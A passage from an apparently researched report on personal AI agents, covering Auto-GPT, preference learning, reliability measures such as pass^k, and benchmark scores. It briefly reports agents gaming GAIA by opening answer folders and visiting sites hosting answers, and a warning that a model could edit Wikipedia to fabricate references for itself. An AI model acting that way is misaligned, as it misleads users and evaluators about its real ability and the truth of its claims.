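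Their other experiments raise a doubt about self-criticism. On arithmetic and common-sense questions, the researchers stopped the criticism as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. Without this help, the model sometimes found fault with right answers, and its results were no better than without criticism, or were worse. A personal agent has no correct answers to check against, so it can't use them to decide when to stop. The agent in the study also struggled with long plans and with tasks that depended on how a page looked, such as counting shapes. The researchers left out some tasks because the HTML was too long for the model.

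### Why Auto-GPT went in circles

Auto-GPT brought these ideas to the public in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, wrote it as free software, using no new model or training data. It ran GPT-4 in a loop and let anyone with access to the model type in a goal. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, counts 44,000 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub within seven days.

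Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* follows an agent tasked with creating a recipe for vegan chocolate. GPT-4 first gave the agent a name, RecipeGPT, and a list of goals. On each pass, GPT-4 then received the goals, the permitted commands and a summary of what the agent had done so far. It responded with its thoughts, reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and a command. Auto-GPT executed the command and stored the result, and GPT-4 wrote a new summary for the next pass. By default, a person had to approve every command, but they could let the agent take a chosen number of steps unattended.

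*On AutoGPT*, a blog post from the first weeks of the excitement, concluded that Auto-GPT had accomplished close to nothing. The program strayed from its task, left work half finished or got stuck in a loop, and most of the favourable reports were about things GPT-4 could already do on its own. Some people liked it for market research.

Early measurements were slightly more favorable. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested Auto-GPT on the first 50 shopping instructions from WebShop. With GPT-4, it bought something in 34 cases and the right item in 12, a success rate of 24%. A simpler agent, which WebShop's creators had trained by imitation, managed about 23%. On ALFWorld, Auto-GPT completed 48.5% of the tasks with GPT-4 but only 7.5% with the older GPT-3.5, so its performance depended heavily on the model. It performed poorly when given only descriptions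 of its tools, and improved when the researchers added a few examples of each tool in use. *AutoGen* (2023), which presents a framework for combining several agents, also reports difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow the instructions for MiniWoB++.

The looping probably had several causes. If the summary left out a failed attempt, GPT-4 had no record of it and could easily propose it again. Poor memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because ReAct agents repeated themselves even with the full history in their input. Yao and colleagues suspected that this repetition came from their method of always choosing the most likely next word. Language models continue patterns in their input, so a history that contains the same failed search three times can make a fourth more likely.

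Xiao blames the limited set of commands and GPT-4's difficulty breaking a large problem into parts those commands could handle. An agent with no command for what it needs to do can only keep trying the commands it has.

Auto-GPT also lacked a good stopping rule. WebGPT had to stop after 100 actions and ReAct after seven on HotpotQA, but Auto-GPT ran until it marked its goal as reached or the user interrupted it. Goals such as "research the market" have no obvious end. Some users left it running overnight and found it still in a loop in the morning.

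Every step cost money because it was a call to GPT-4. OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of a word, and Xiao assumed that each call filled the model's context window of 8,000 tokens. With 6,400 tokens of input at $0.03 per thousand and 1,600 of output at $0.06 per thousand, a step cost $0.288 and a small task of 50 steps cost $14.40. Auto-GPT could not save a successful series of steps and reuse it, so a user who paid that for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving one.

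### Programming interfaces and screens

These systems acted in two main ways. Toolformer used programming interfaces, which let one program send structured requests to another. CC-Net used a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would.

| | Programming interface | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what the provider has opened to other programs | Almost anything a person can operate |
| Length of a task | Often one or a few calls | Often ten or more clicks |
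| Speed and cost | Quick and cheap | Slow and expensive, since each step may need its own model call |
| Typical errors | Wrong tool, wrong date or amount, misread reply | Wrong button, missed pop-up, filter that resets itself |

Clicking through a website can take much more time and money than using a programming interface. Adept's Salesforce demonstration replaced ten or more clicks with one sentence from the user, but the agent still had to make the clicks. At Xiao's prices and his estimate of about ten seconds per call, ten clicks with GPT-4 would have taken 100 seconds and cost up to $2.88. A single call through a programming interface would have taken ten seconds and cost up to 29 cents. Prices and speeds have changed a great deal since then, but each extra decision still gives the agent another chance to make a mistake.

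The argument for having an agent use a screen is that it can then work with more services. Without the screen, it can't book a table at the restaurant described earlier, which takes bookings only through its own website.

ACT-1 and Kim's agent took a middle course. They acted on the elements of a page, such as a named button, without working out where to point a mouse. CC-Net is the best evidence on this choice. When Humphreys and colleagues removed the DOM and left only the screenshot, performance fell by 75%. Removing the screenshot did much less harm. That result overstates the DOM's value, because in MiniWoB++ even drawings appear in it as text, which the researchers point out wouldn't be true of computer tasks in general. They also tried letting the agent act directly on page elements. It did worse than with the mouse and keyboard, since it could no longer drag things or click on a particular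 spot in a drawing. This comparison was biased too, because all the demonstrations came from people using a mouse.

Relying on page structure was a sensible compromise while models were poor at interpreting images. It fails when the HTML is too long for the model to read or when the meaning is in an image.

A programming interface also limits the damage an agent can do. WebGPT could not edit a Wikipedia page or buy anything, because its commands did not include those actions. An agent that works through the screen can press every button its user can. OpenAI's dots, described above, connect to apps and also have their own computer, so developers no longer have to choose between the two approaches.

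### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

The action loop has changed little since 2022. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on models for industrial 3D printing, still describes ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation. Developers' methods for training the model inside the loop have changed more.

In 2023, most agents relied on models trained to continue text and answer questions, so developers had to use the prompt to make them take actions. In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly trained models on the tasks themselves. They gave a model a task whose result a program could check, had it attempt the task many times and rewarded it for the successful runs. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. It operated a web browser through the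 buttons, menus and text fields on the screen. By March 2026, computer use was a built-in ability of OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4.

WebGPT had already received its reward at the end of a whole run, and CC-Net had learned from automatic checks. But WebGPT's reward was only a prediction of what people would like, and reinforcement learning can push a model towards answers that score well without being better. CC-Net had a reliable reward but started with almost no knowledge, so it needed 2.4 million demonstrations. A large language model has already learned roughly how to do tasks such as booking a flight, so it will sometimes succeed at a new task without any demonstration, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

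This kind of training also addresses Auto-GPT's worst fault, which was repeating the same search until it reached the step limit. A run that does this earns no reward, so the model becomes less likely to do it. During practice, the model also encounters its own mistakes, which are rare in demonstrations by competent people. This training requires many practice tasks and safe places to run them, which is one reason the simulated worlds discussed later in this report became useful.

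Developers also need to be careful about what they reward. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If it happened to do this during training, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior. Their model, WebGPT, could not fill in forms, but a personal agent has to do so to book and buy things.

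## How an agent learns what its user wants

A personal agent needs to know both how to do a task and what its user wants. A model can learn to book flights by practicing on many bookings, but that practice can't teach it that a particular user hates connections or has to be home by six on Thursdays.

Li and colleagues design their personal agent around a foundation model connected to two stores of information about the user. User context describes the present, such as where the user is and what they are doing. User memory holds activity logs, a profile and notes on personality. They compare the foundation model to an operating system's kernel, the core program that manages everything else, and compare the context and memory to the records a system keeps while it runs.

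An agent needs this information to reach level 4 on their scale, where it offers help unasked, because the right help varies from person to person. In one of their examples, a user falls in the bathroom, and the agent has to choose between asking the user, telling the family and calling for help. A good choice depends on the user's age and health as well as the fall.

### Facts, limits and preferences

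People mix several kinds of statement when they talk about what they want. AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, a guide from a series of conferences for software developers, separates them with examples from a calendar, much like these:

| Statement | Kind | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting lasts 30 minutes. | Fact | Look for gaps of at least 30 minutes |
| Never double-book me. | Firm limit | Rule out every slot that overlaps |
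| I generally prefer afternoons. | Preference | Put afternoon slots higher on the list |
| Find a morning slot for this one. | Instruction for one task | Offer mornings now and keep the preference for afternoons |

An agent makes errors when it mistakes one kind of statement for another. If it stores the last statement as a preference, it will go on suggesting mornings for months. If it treats the preference for afternoons as a limit, it will report that the week is full when there is a free hour at eleven.

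A user's preference also doesn't give the agent permission to act. *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, by Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, makes this point by dividing a user's advice into authorization (what the agent may do), obligation (what it must do when a certain event occurs) and preference, which only ranks the options. The paper describes PTIME, a calendar assistant that SRI built in the 2000s in a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

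### PTIME and the early meeting

PTIME's designers interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI about how they scheduled meetings and settled conflicts. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) reports that people considered a meeting's importance, its urgency and their relationship to the host, among other things, but differed considerably in how much weight they gave each factor.

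Preferences about time can depend on who is asking. AI Engineer uses PTIME to give the example of someone who dislikes early meetings but may still accept one that a manager requests. An agent that declined the manager's invitation because of that dislike would make the wrong decision, even though the preference is real.

The simplest way to score a possible meeting is to rate it on each criterion, multiply each rating by a weight and add up the results. A manager's request can then outweigh an early start, but the early start always costs the same number of points, whoever is asking. Berry and colleagues wanted the criteria to affect one another, so they added a term for each pair:

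*F* = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *a<sub>ij</sub>* min(*z<sub>i</sub>*, *z<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is how well a schedule does on criterion *i*, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that criterion, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* describes how criteria *i* and *j* interact. A negative *a<sub>ij</sub>* means a good result on one partly makes up for a bad result on the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that time has a weight of 0.6, participants have a weight of 0.8 and the interaction between them is −0.4. An early slot rates 0.1 for time and an afternoon slot 0.9. A distant colleague rates 0.1 as a participant and the manager rates 1. The scores are then:

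| Who is asking | Early slot | Afternoon slot | Cost of the early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant colleague | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Manager | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The user would still rather see the manager in the afternoon, but the early hour matters only a third as much.

PTIME scored schedules on seven criteria, including duration, location and overlaps with other meetings. It used a weight for each criterion and a number for each of the 21 pairs of criteria, making 28 numbers per user. Few people could state all 28, so users sorted the criteria by importance and PTIME calculated initial numbers from their answers. It then adjusted the numbers according to which schedules they chose. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, recalls that PTIME typically displayed ten schedules, some for their high scores and others for variety, and learned from both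 the chosen schedule and the rejected ones. Over time, the learned numbers counted for more than the initial ones.

It is unclear how much of this helped. Users were satisfied, but the preferences they stated to PTIME correlated only weakly with their real ones. The 2007 tests did not show that numbers based on a user's answers worked better than random ones. An acceptable schedule was usually among the first three, so learning had little room to improve the results, and users may have taken the first acceptable one.

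AI Engineer describes a later test in which 15 people scheduled invented events in a fake calendar for four weeks. Nobody had to attend these events, so a bad choice had no consequences. Yorke-Smith concludes that the project team gave too little attention to whether the technology was useful, and that many such systems need testing in real use.

People also discover some preferences only when they see a proposal. In a sample dialogue by Berry and colleagues, a user asks for a group meeting early the next week. PTIME can't fit it in and offers four compromises, one of which overlaps a seminar. The user says she doesn't mind some overlap and asks for more options like that. *I Want It That Way* (2023), a paper on scheduling with language models, gives the example of someone who wants a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of back-to-back meetings. PTIME had no criterion for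 breaks, but with a language model the user can at least type the request in their own words.

### Four ways to store what the agent learns

The simplest method is to add text to the prompt. The user writes a few lines, such as "I live in Chicago, I don't eat meat, keep emails short", and the software puts them in front of every request. The software doesn't have to search for anything, and the user can read and correct every word.

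But the text can go out of date between edits, so an agent may keep booking flights from Chicago after its user has moved to Denver. The model also receives the same text in every situation, so a note that the user is vegetarian, which helps when ordering dinner for one, may lead it to order only vegetarian food for an office party. Models also used to have little room for this text. The small model in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) could take only 512 tokens, less than a page, for the request and the information about the user together.

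Retrieval avoids that limit. The software stores the user's past messages, bookings and documents, searches them for each request and adds the few best matches to the prompt. Some systems look for shared words. Others convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and use a vector database to find the closest ones. Park's generative agents ranked memories by recency and importance as well as similarity.

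Searching for the most similar text can miss the most useful text. A search for "flight to Boston" will find last year's tickets to Boston but will probably miss a message that reads "the doctor wants me to keep the knee straight until March", which matters more for the choice of seat. A search may also return both an old address and a new one, and without dates the model can't tell which is current.

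A third option is a written profile, a short description of the user that a model writes from old messages and the software adds to the prompt. A profile can capture a pattern that no single message contains, such as a habit of refusing meetings around the school run. But it consists of inferences, and a wrong one is hard to notice without the original messages. AI Engineer reports that one person discussed Thailand and Turkey as alternatives and went only to Thailand, but the assistant's memory recorded two trips.

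A profile can also record a preference without the circumstances in which it holds. Someone may want short engineering summaries but a long, detailed diary, and an agent that applied the note "prefers concise writing" to both would make the diary too short.

Finally, developers can train the model on the user's data. Training changes the model's parameters, so there is no separate record to search, and what the model has learned can affect anything it writes. This suits things that are hard to describe, such as a person's tone in emails. It is a poor way to store an address, because the user can't correct it directly and the old one may persist until someone trains the model again.

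Li and colleagues asked industry experts which method they preferred. About two-thirds favoured combining training with information in the prompt, and 44% did not believe that the prompt alone could get an agent to level 4. They suggest that the doubters may have been thinking of models for specialised fields, where developers had paid little attention to prompting. The survey covered only 25 people at eight companies.

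### What people's behaviour reveals

An agent that builds a profile or trains on past choices has to interpret behaviour, which is often ambiguous. Calendar Apprentice, an assistant that Tom Mitchell and colleagues described in 1994, learned from corrections. In their example, a user shortened a suggested meeting from 60 minutes to 30, and the program used the change to improve later suggestions, even though the user might only have been busy that day.

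Accepting a suggestion is no clearer a sign of what the user wants, because an agent's suggestions influence the choices it learns from. Suppose it lists morning flights first and the user, in a hurry, takes the top one. If the agent records a preference for morning flights, it will list them first again. AI Engineer cites simulations of recommendation systems by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in which this kind of learning could make what people consume more alike without making them better off.

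What people want also changes. In a 2025 study by Yan Xu and colleagues, summarised by AI Engineer, 14 people used chatbots for two to four weeks to help with their New Year's resolutions. At first they wanted ideas for things to do. After a week, routines, tracking and encouragement became more relevant. Sometimes incorrect context made the chatbots' help less relevant and nobody corrected it, so an agent can't assume its memory is right just because its user hasn't complained.

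Human assistants have the same difficulty. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a calendar assistant that learns by reinforcement learning, argues that when human assistants handle many requests for many people, their decisions gradually diverge from what their employer would choose.

### Testing whether personal information helps

LaMP, an early benchmark that Salemi and colleagues introduced in 2023, has seven tasks. In three of them, the model predicts a choice: which paper an author would cite, which of 15 tags a user would give a film, or how many stars a user would give a product. In the other four, it writes a short text, such as a news headline, the title of a scholarly paper or a paraphrase of a tweet. Each item comes with the user's earlier texts and a reference answer.

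*Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained the component that selects which earlier texts to add to the prompt. Its best method improved on the previous best results by a useful but modest 5.5% on average, and its methods made statistically significant gains on six of the seven tasks.

Even a clear gain on LaMP may not come from knowing the user. When a model has to write a headline about a flood, an earlier headline about a flood could help no matter who wrote it. A fair test has to separate the effect of using a similar text from the effect of using the user's own text. *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization* (2024) does this by giving the model either a similar text or a random one, taken either from the same user or from the whole collection.

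Researchers were still using LaMP in September 2026, when *Less Is Personal* used six of its tasks to look for the smallest sufficient profile. A smaller profile would reduce the cost of a request and the amount of personal data in it.

LaMP scores a model on how well it matches what the user did before, which works better for writing headlines than for running errands. Someone who usually stays near the airport may want to stay near the beach this time. A good assistant would find out, but a model in LaMP can't ask the user.

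### "Book me a flight to Boston on Friday"

This request leaves out most of what an airline needs. Suppose the user lives in Chicago and sends it on a Tuesday. The calendar shows a meeting in Boston at 9 a.m. on Friday and nothing after it until Monday. The agent also has records of four work trips to Boston.

| Gap | What the agent can find | Fill or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Departure airport | O'Hare on all four trips, and the calendar has the user in Chicago on Thursday | Fill |
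| Passenger's full name | Stored with the earlier bookings | Fill |
| Seat | Aisle on all four trips | Fill |
| Departure time | Even a six o'clock flight would land after nine, since Boston is an hour ahead | Ask |
| Return | Same day on earlier trips, but this weekend is free | Ask |
| Who pays | The employer paid before, but a weekend away might be private | Ask only if the user stays |

The departure time is the most interesting gap because the agent knows when the flights land and when the meeting starts, and those times conflict with the request. The user may have forgotten the time difference, or may have arranged to join the meeting late. The agent can't tell which from its memory of earlier trips. It can ask about both the departure and the return in one message: "Your meeting starts before the first Friday flight lands. Should I book Thursday evening instead, and will you come back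 on Friday or stay for the weekend?"

A question is worth asking when

*pC* > *q*,

where *p* is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, *C* is the cost of the mistake and *q* is the cost of answering the question. Say an answer takes half a minute. If the agent is 95% sure about the aisle seat and a change would take five minutes, guessing costs an average of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 minutes, so it should guess. If the return date is a coin toss and changing the ticket would take an hour, guessing costs 30 minutes.

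This calculation fails when the agent is confident for bad reasons. An agent with an outdated address might be 99% sure of the wrong airport and never ask. A simple safeguard is for the agent to state its assumptions alongside its questions ("from O'Hare, aisle seat") so that the user can object.

When an agent doesn't know what a user prefers, it is sometimes better to offer options than to ask a question. Most people can't say in advance how much more they would pay to leave an hour later, but they can quickly choose from three flights with prices, much as Helen did with her meetings. Neither an answer nor a choice gives the agent permission to buy the ticket, which is a matter of delegation.

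The agent also has to decide what to remember. AI Engineer recommends letting users correct one result without changing how the agent handles similar tasks in future. Otherwise, the agent could mistake a user's decision to stay in Boston until Sunday on one trip for a lasting preference for long stays.

### Whether agents ask when they should

WebShop and MiniWoB++, the shopping and web benchmarks described earlier, could not measure whether an agent notices that it needs more information, because they gave the agent an instruction but no one to ask about it.

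π-Bench, which Haoran Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, comes closer. As AI Engineer summarises it, the benchmark has 100 tasks that each take several exchanges with a user. It scores how well an agent works out what the user intends separately from how complete the final result is. The researchers also ran three models without the sessions that came before each task. This reduced the first score more than the second. An agent that has lost its memory of the user may therefore still produce a complete result, such as a valid ticket to Boston, while leaving the user to point out what it should have anticipated.

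This is only indirect evidence about asking questions, since an agent can also work out an intention from memory. The users in π-Bench were also simulated, so they didn't get tired of answering. Counting the questions wouldn't be enough either, because an extra one can save the user work. A better test would mix requests that need a question with requests that don't, and would penalise an agent both for guessing the return date and for checking the aisle seat a fifth time.

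## Reliability: why doing a task once is not enough

An agent can correctly interpret a request and still get the errand wrong, because a mistake in any of the errand's many steps can spoil the result. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the errand succeeds with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 95% per step, an errand of 20 steps succeeds about 36% of the time.

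| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The agents in the last two rows would look almost the same on a test of single steps, but over 100 steps one succeeds 37% of the time and the other 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 693.

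### How real agents depart from the formula

In the formula, every mistake is final, but an agent in an action loop sees the result of each action and can often correct its mistakes. In the house search described earlier, the agent noticed that the site had cleared the price limit and set it again. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but corrects four out of five of those mistakes. Only 1% of steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

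Mistakes also aren't independent. An agent with an old address in its memory may put it in the order form, the delivery note and the calendar, making three mistakes in one errand from a single cause. When mistakes cluster like this, more errands are free of mistakes than *p<sup>n</sup>* predicts for the same average error rate.

A mistake can also make the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. They made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

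Researchers have tried to measure the combined effect by comparing tasks of different lengths. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines the length of a software task as the time a person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are only a quarter to a sixth as long as those it completes half the time. METR's researchers also read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake than GPT-4, which tended to repeat it. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information, both of which are common in personal errands.

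The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a rule for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, it has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so 70% becomes 49%. An agent with a half-life of two hours would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

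Ord has since changed his mind and now concludes that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this conclusion and explains why the data can't establish it. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks and never fails on the other half. In the first hour, 25% of runs fail. Most of the surviving runs are on the easy tasks, so only 17% of those runs fail in the second hour, although the risk within each task hasn't changed. Researchers can tell whether the risk falls within a task only by running the same task many times.

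*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) controlled the length of its tasks directly and recorded 10,664 runs. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant proportion per unit of length, as *p<sup>n</sup>* predicts. In the other eight, success dropped sharply past a certain length, and strong models were nearly perfect up to that point. The type of task seemed to matter almost as much as the model. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guess for a new errand, but a success rate measured on one kind of errand may not apply to another.

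### Success every time

Most tests run an agent once on each task and report the average. An average of 75% could mean that the agent always succeeds at three-quarters of the tasks and always fails at the rest, or that it succeeds at each task three times out of four. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first kind of agent, but they can't safely hand any task to the second.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. This measure distinguishes the two agents. For four attempts, it is 75% for the first agent and 32% for the second.

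To estimate it, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and average this fraction over all tasks:

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*, and C(*c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. If an agent orders the weekly groceries correctly in six of eight trials, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four trials contain no failure. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 21%, even though the agent succeeded in 75% of the trials. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average because it can count the same successful trial more than once.

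Programmers often use a measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@*k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In the grocery example, pass@4 is 100%, since any four trials must include at least two of the six successes. This measure suits someone who can generate four versions of a program, test them and keep one that works. It is much less useful for groceries, because the shop would deliver the orders from all four attempts.

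Small failure rates become noticeable when an agent repeats an errand. An agent that gets a weekly order right 99% of the time has only a 59% chance of going a year without a mistake.

### When delegation pays

The earlier calculation for a 20-minute errand extends to any errand. Let *S* be the time a successful errand saves, *Q* the time the user spends giving instructions and checking, and *L* the loss from an error, on top of having to do the errand anyway. A success gains *S* − *Q* and a failure loses *Q* + *L*. If the agent succeeds with probability *s*, the average gain is

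*s*(*S* − *Q*) − (1 − *s*)(*Q* + *L*) = *s*(*S* + *L*) − (*Q* + *L*).

Delegation pays when this is above zero, which means when

*s* > (*Q* + *L*) / (*S* + *L*).

For the same errand, with *S* = 20 minutes and *Q* = 5, the rule gives:

| Loss from an error | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 60 minutes | 81% |
| 600 minutes | 98% |
| 6,000 minutes | 99.75% |

When the loss from a failure is much larger than the time a success saves, making that loss ten times larger cuts the failure rate the user can accept to about a tenth. So an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is well worth using to find a plumber's phone number, but not to pay the plumber if a payment to the wrong account would take days to recover.

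Checking an agent's work takes time but can reduce the loss when it fails. If five more minutes of checking reduced that loss from 600 minutes to 60, the agent would need to succeed only 88% of the time instead of 98%. But if explaining and checking take as long as doing the errand, even a perfectly reliable agent can't save time.

### Five early tests and their later scores

In 2023 and 2024, researchers introduced five benchmarks relevant to personal agents. All five consist of what Joon Sung Park calls hard-edged tasks, where the result is either right or wrong. Unlike MiniWoB++, they use realistic websites, applications or conversations.

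| Benchmark | Task | People | Early agents | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (2023) | Answer questions by searching the web, reading files and reasoning | 92% | 15% | 79.2% (2026) |
| WebArena (2023) | Use working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites | 78% | 14% | 58.1% (January 2025) |
| AssistantBench (2024) | Answer time-consuming questions using the live web | – | under 26% | – |
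| OSWorld (2024) | Use ordinary applications on a full computer system | 72% | 12% | 90.2% (July 2026) |
| τ-bench (2024) | Serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline | – | under 50% | 79.5% (2026, corrected airline tasks) |

For GAIA, Mialon and colleagues wrote 466 questions, each with a single correct answer that a program can check. Easy questions need one tool or a short chain of reasoning, and the hardest need long plans with many actions. People answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. The most accurate of the 15 agents on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA scored 79.2% on a subset of 165 questions.

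Some earlier scores on this test were suspect. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of the software its researchers used to run GAIA. The correct answers were in a folder that the agents could open, and the names of other folders revealed which benchmark they were taking. In many cases, agents had gone to a website that hosts a copy of the answers. The researchers fixed all three problems. They also found faults that had lowered agents' scores, including a missing component that made every task with an Excel file fail.

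WebArena tests agents on tasks such as changing an order in a shop's control panel or posting in a forum, and a program checks the outcome. Zhou and colleagues, who created the benchmark, reported success rates of 78% for people and 14% for their best GPT-4 agent. The website gentic.news lists 58.1% for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, in January 2025. The benchmark's 812 tasks are less varied than they look because they come from 241 templates.

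For AssistantBench, Yoran and colleagues collected 214 questions that people might really ask an assistant, such as which gyms near a certain park have classes before 7 a.m. No early agent reached 26%. Using live websites makes the test realistic but hard to maintain, because a gym can change its timetable after someone has recorded the correct answer. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Princeton researchers ran AssistantBench and eight other benchmarks under standard conditions, but Princeton has since paused adding new models to the *HAL* website.

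*OSWorld* is the benchmark that comes closest to what Adept promised in 2022. The agent works in real applications on a real operating system, and many tasks involve more than one application. It has 369 tasks and 134 scoring functions, which inspect the state of the computer afterwards. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best early model completed 12.24%. The models mostly had trouble finding the right place to click and knowing how the software worked.

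The researchers repaired faulty tasks in July 2025 and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists an agent from Intelligence Indeed first with 90.2%. That agent could also act by writing code. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without that ability. Both scores are well above the human score, although people were tested on the original tasks.

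Nearly all the results on this leaderboard come from a single run. One exception is the startup Simular's agent with GPT-5, which averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Similar totals don't mean that the agent succeeded at the same tasks each time. When the agent could make ten attempts at every task and choose among them, it scored 69.9%. This works on a test computer that researchers can reset, but a user can't undo emails the agent sent during the other nine attempts.

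OSWorld 2.0 followed in June 2026. On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, with up to 500 steps per task. The scores include partial credit, so they aren't success rates. A flight booking with only the date wrong might get most of the credit and still be useless.

In **τ-bench**, the agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result. One part of the benchmark is set in a shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools. GPT-4o succeeded at fewer than half of all tasks in the benchmark. In the shop, the share of tasks it could complete eight times in a row, called pass^8, was below 25%.

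Researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the scoring key and ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.2 scored 51.6% on the original tasks, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, but 67.7% on the 26 tasks without known errors. GPT-5.5, a later model, scored 79.5% on those 26.

### Whether consistency has kept up

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton used ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure what an average score leaves out. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and the corrected τ-bench airline tasks. They planned five runs of each task, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. From the results they calculated consistency,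 robustness and predictability, and averaged the three into a reliability score. They reported safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

They found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always use the same one.

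An agent can score high on consistency even if it usually fails. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs on a task, the researchers define its outcome consistency on that task as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. (The researchers have corrected an error in the first version of the paper, which gave 0 to every task with mixed results.) On GAIA, the least accurate agent and the most accurate one both score 0.84, although the first answers 12.9% of the questions correctly and the second 79.2%.

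Consistent failure is easier to manage than random failure, but it doesn't get the groceries ordered. Rearranging the definition gives a number closer to what a user cares about. With average accuracy *A* and outcome consistency *C*, the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed is roughly

*A* − (1 − *C*)/4.

The table applies this to Princeton's results, including those in *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The values in the last two columns are slightly too high because they come from only a few runs per task.

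| Agent and benchmark | One attempt succeeds | Outcome consistency | Two attempts both succeed | Successes that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 15% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 75% | 95% |
| Least accurate agent, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 9% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 53% | 84% |
| Most accurate agent, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 75% | 95% |

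On the Princeton measure, then, consistency has lagged far behind average success. But someone who has seen an agent complete a task once now has much better reason to expect it to succeed again than they would have had in 2024. The same data support both conclusions because the measure is designed to exclude gains that come only from greater accuracy, whereas a user benefits from any gain in repeat success. After completing a GAIA task once, GPT-5.5 would still fail about one time in six on a second attempt.

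The Princeton study also tested how agents handle faults and changes in wording. Most coped well when a tool crashed or returned an error, but some did badly when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. On GAIA, the agent most sensitive to wording kept only 66% of its original accuracy. This is worrying for personal agents because people don't phrase an errand the same way every week. A test that repeats identical instructions will overstate how consistent a wording-sensitive agent is at home.

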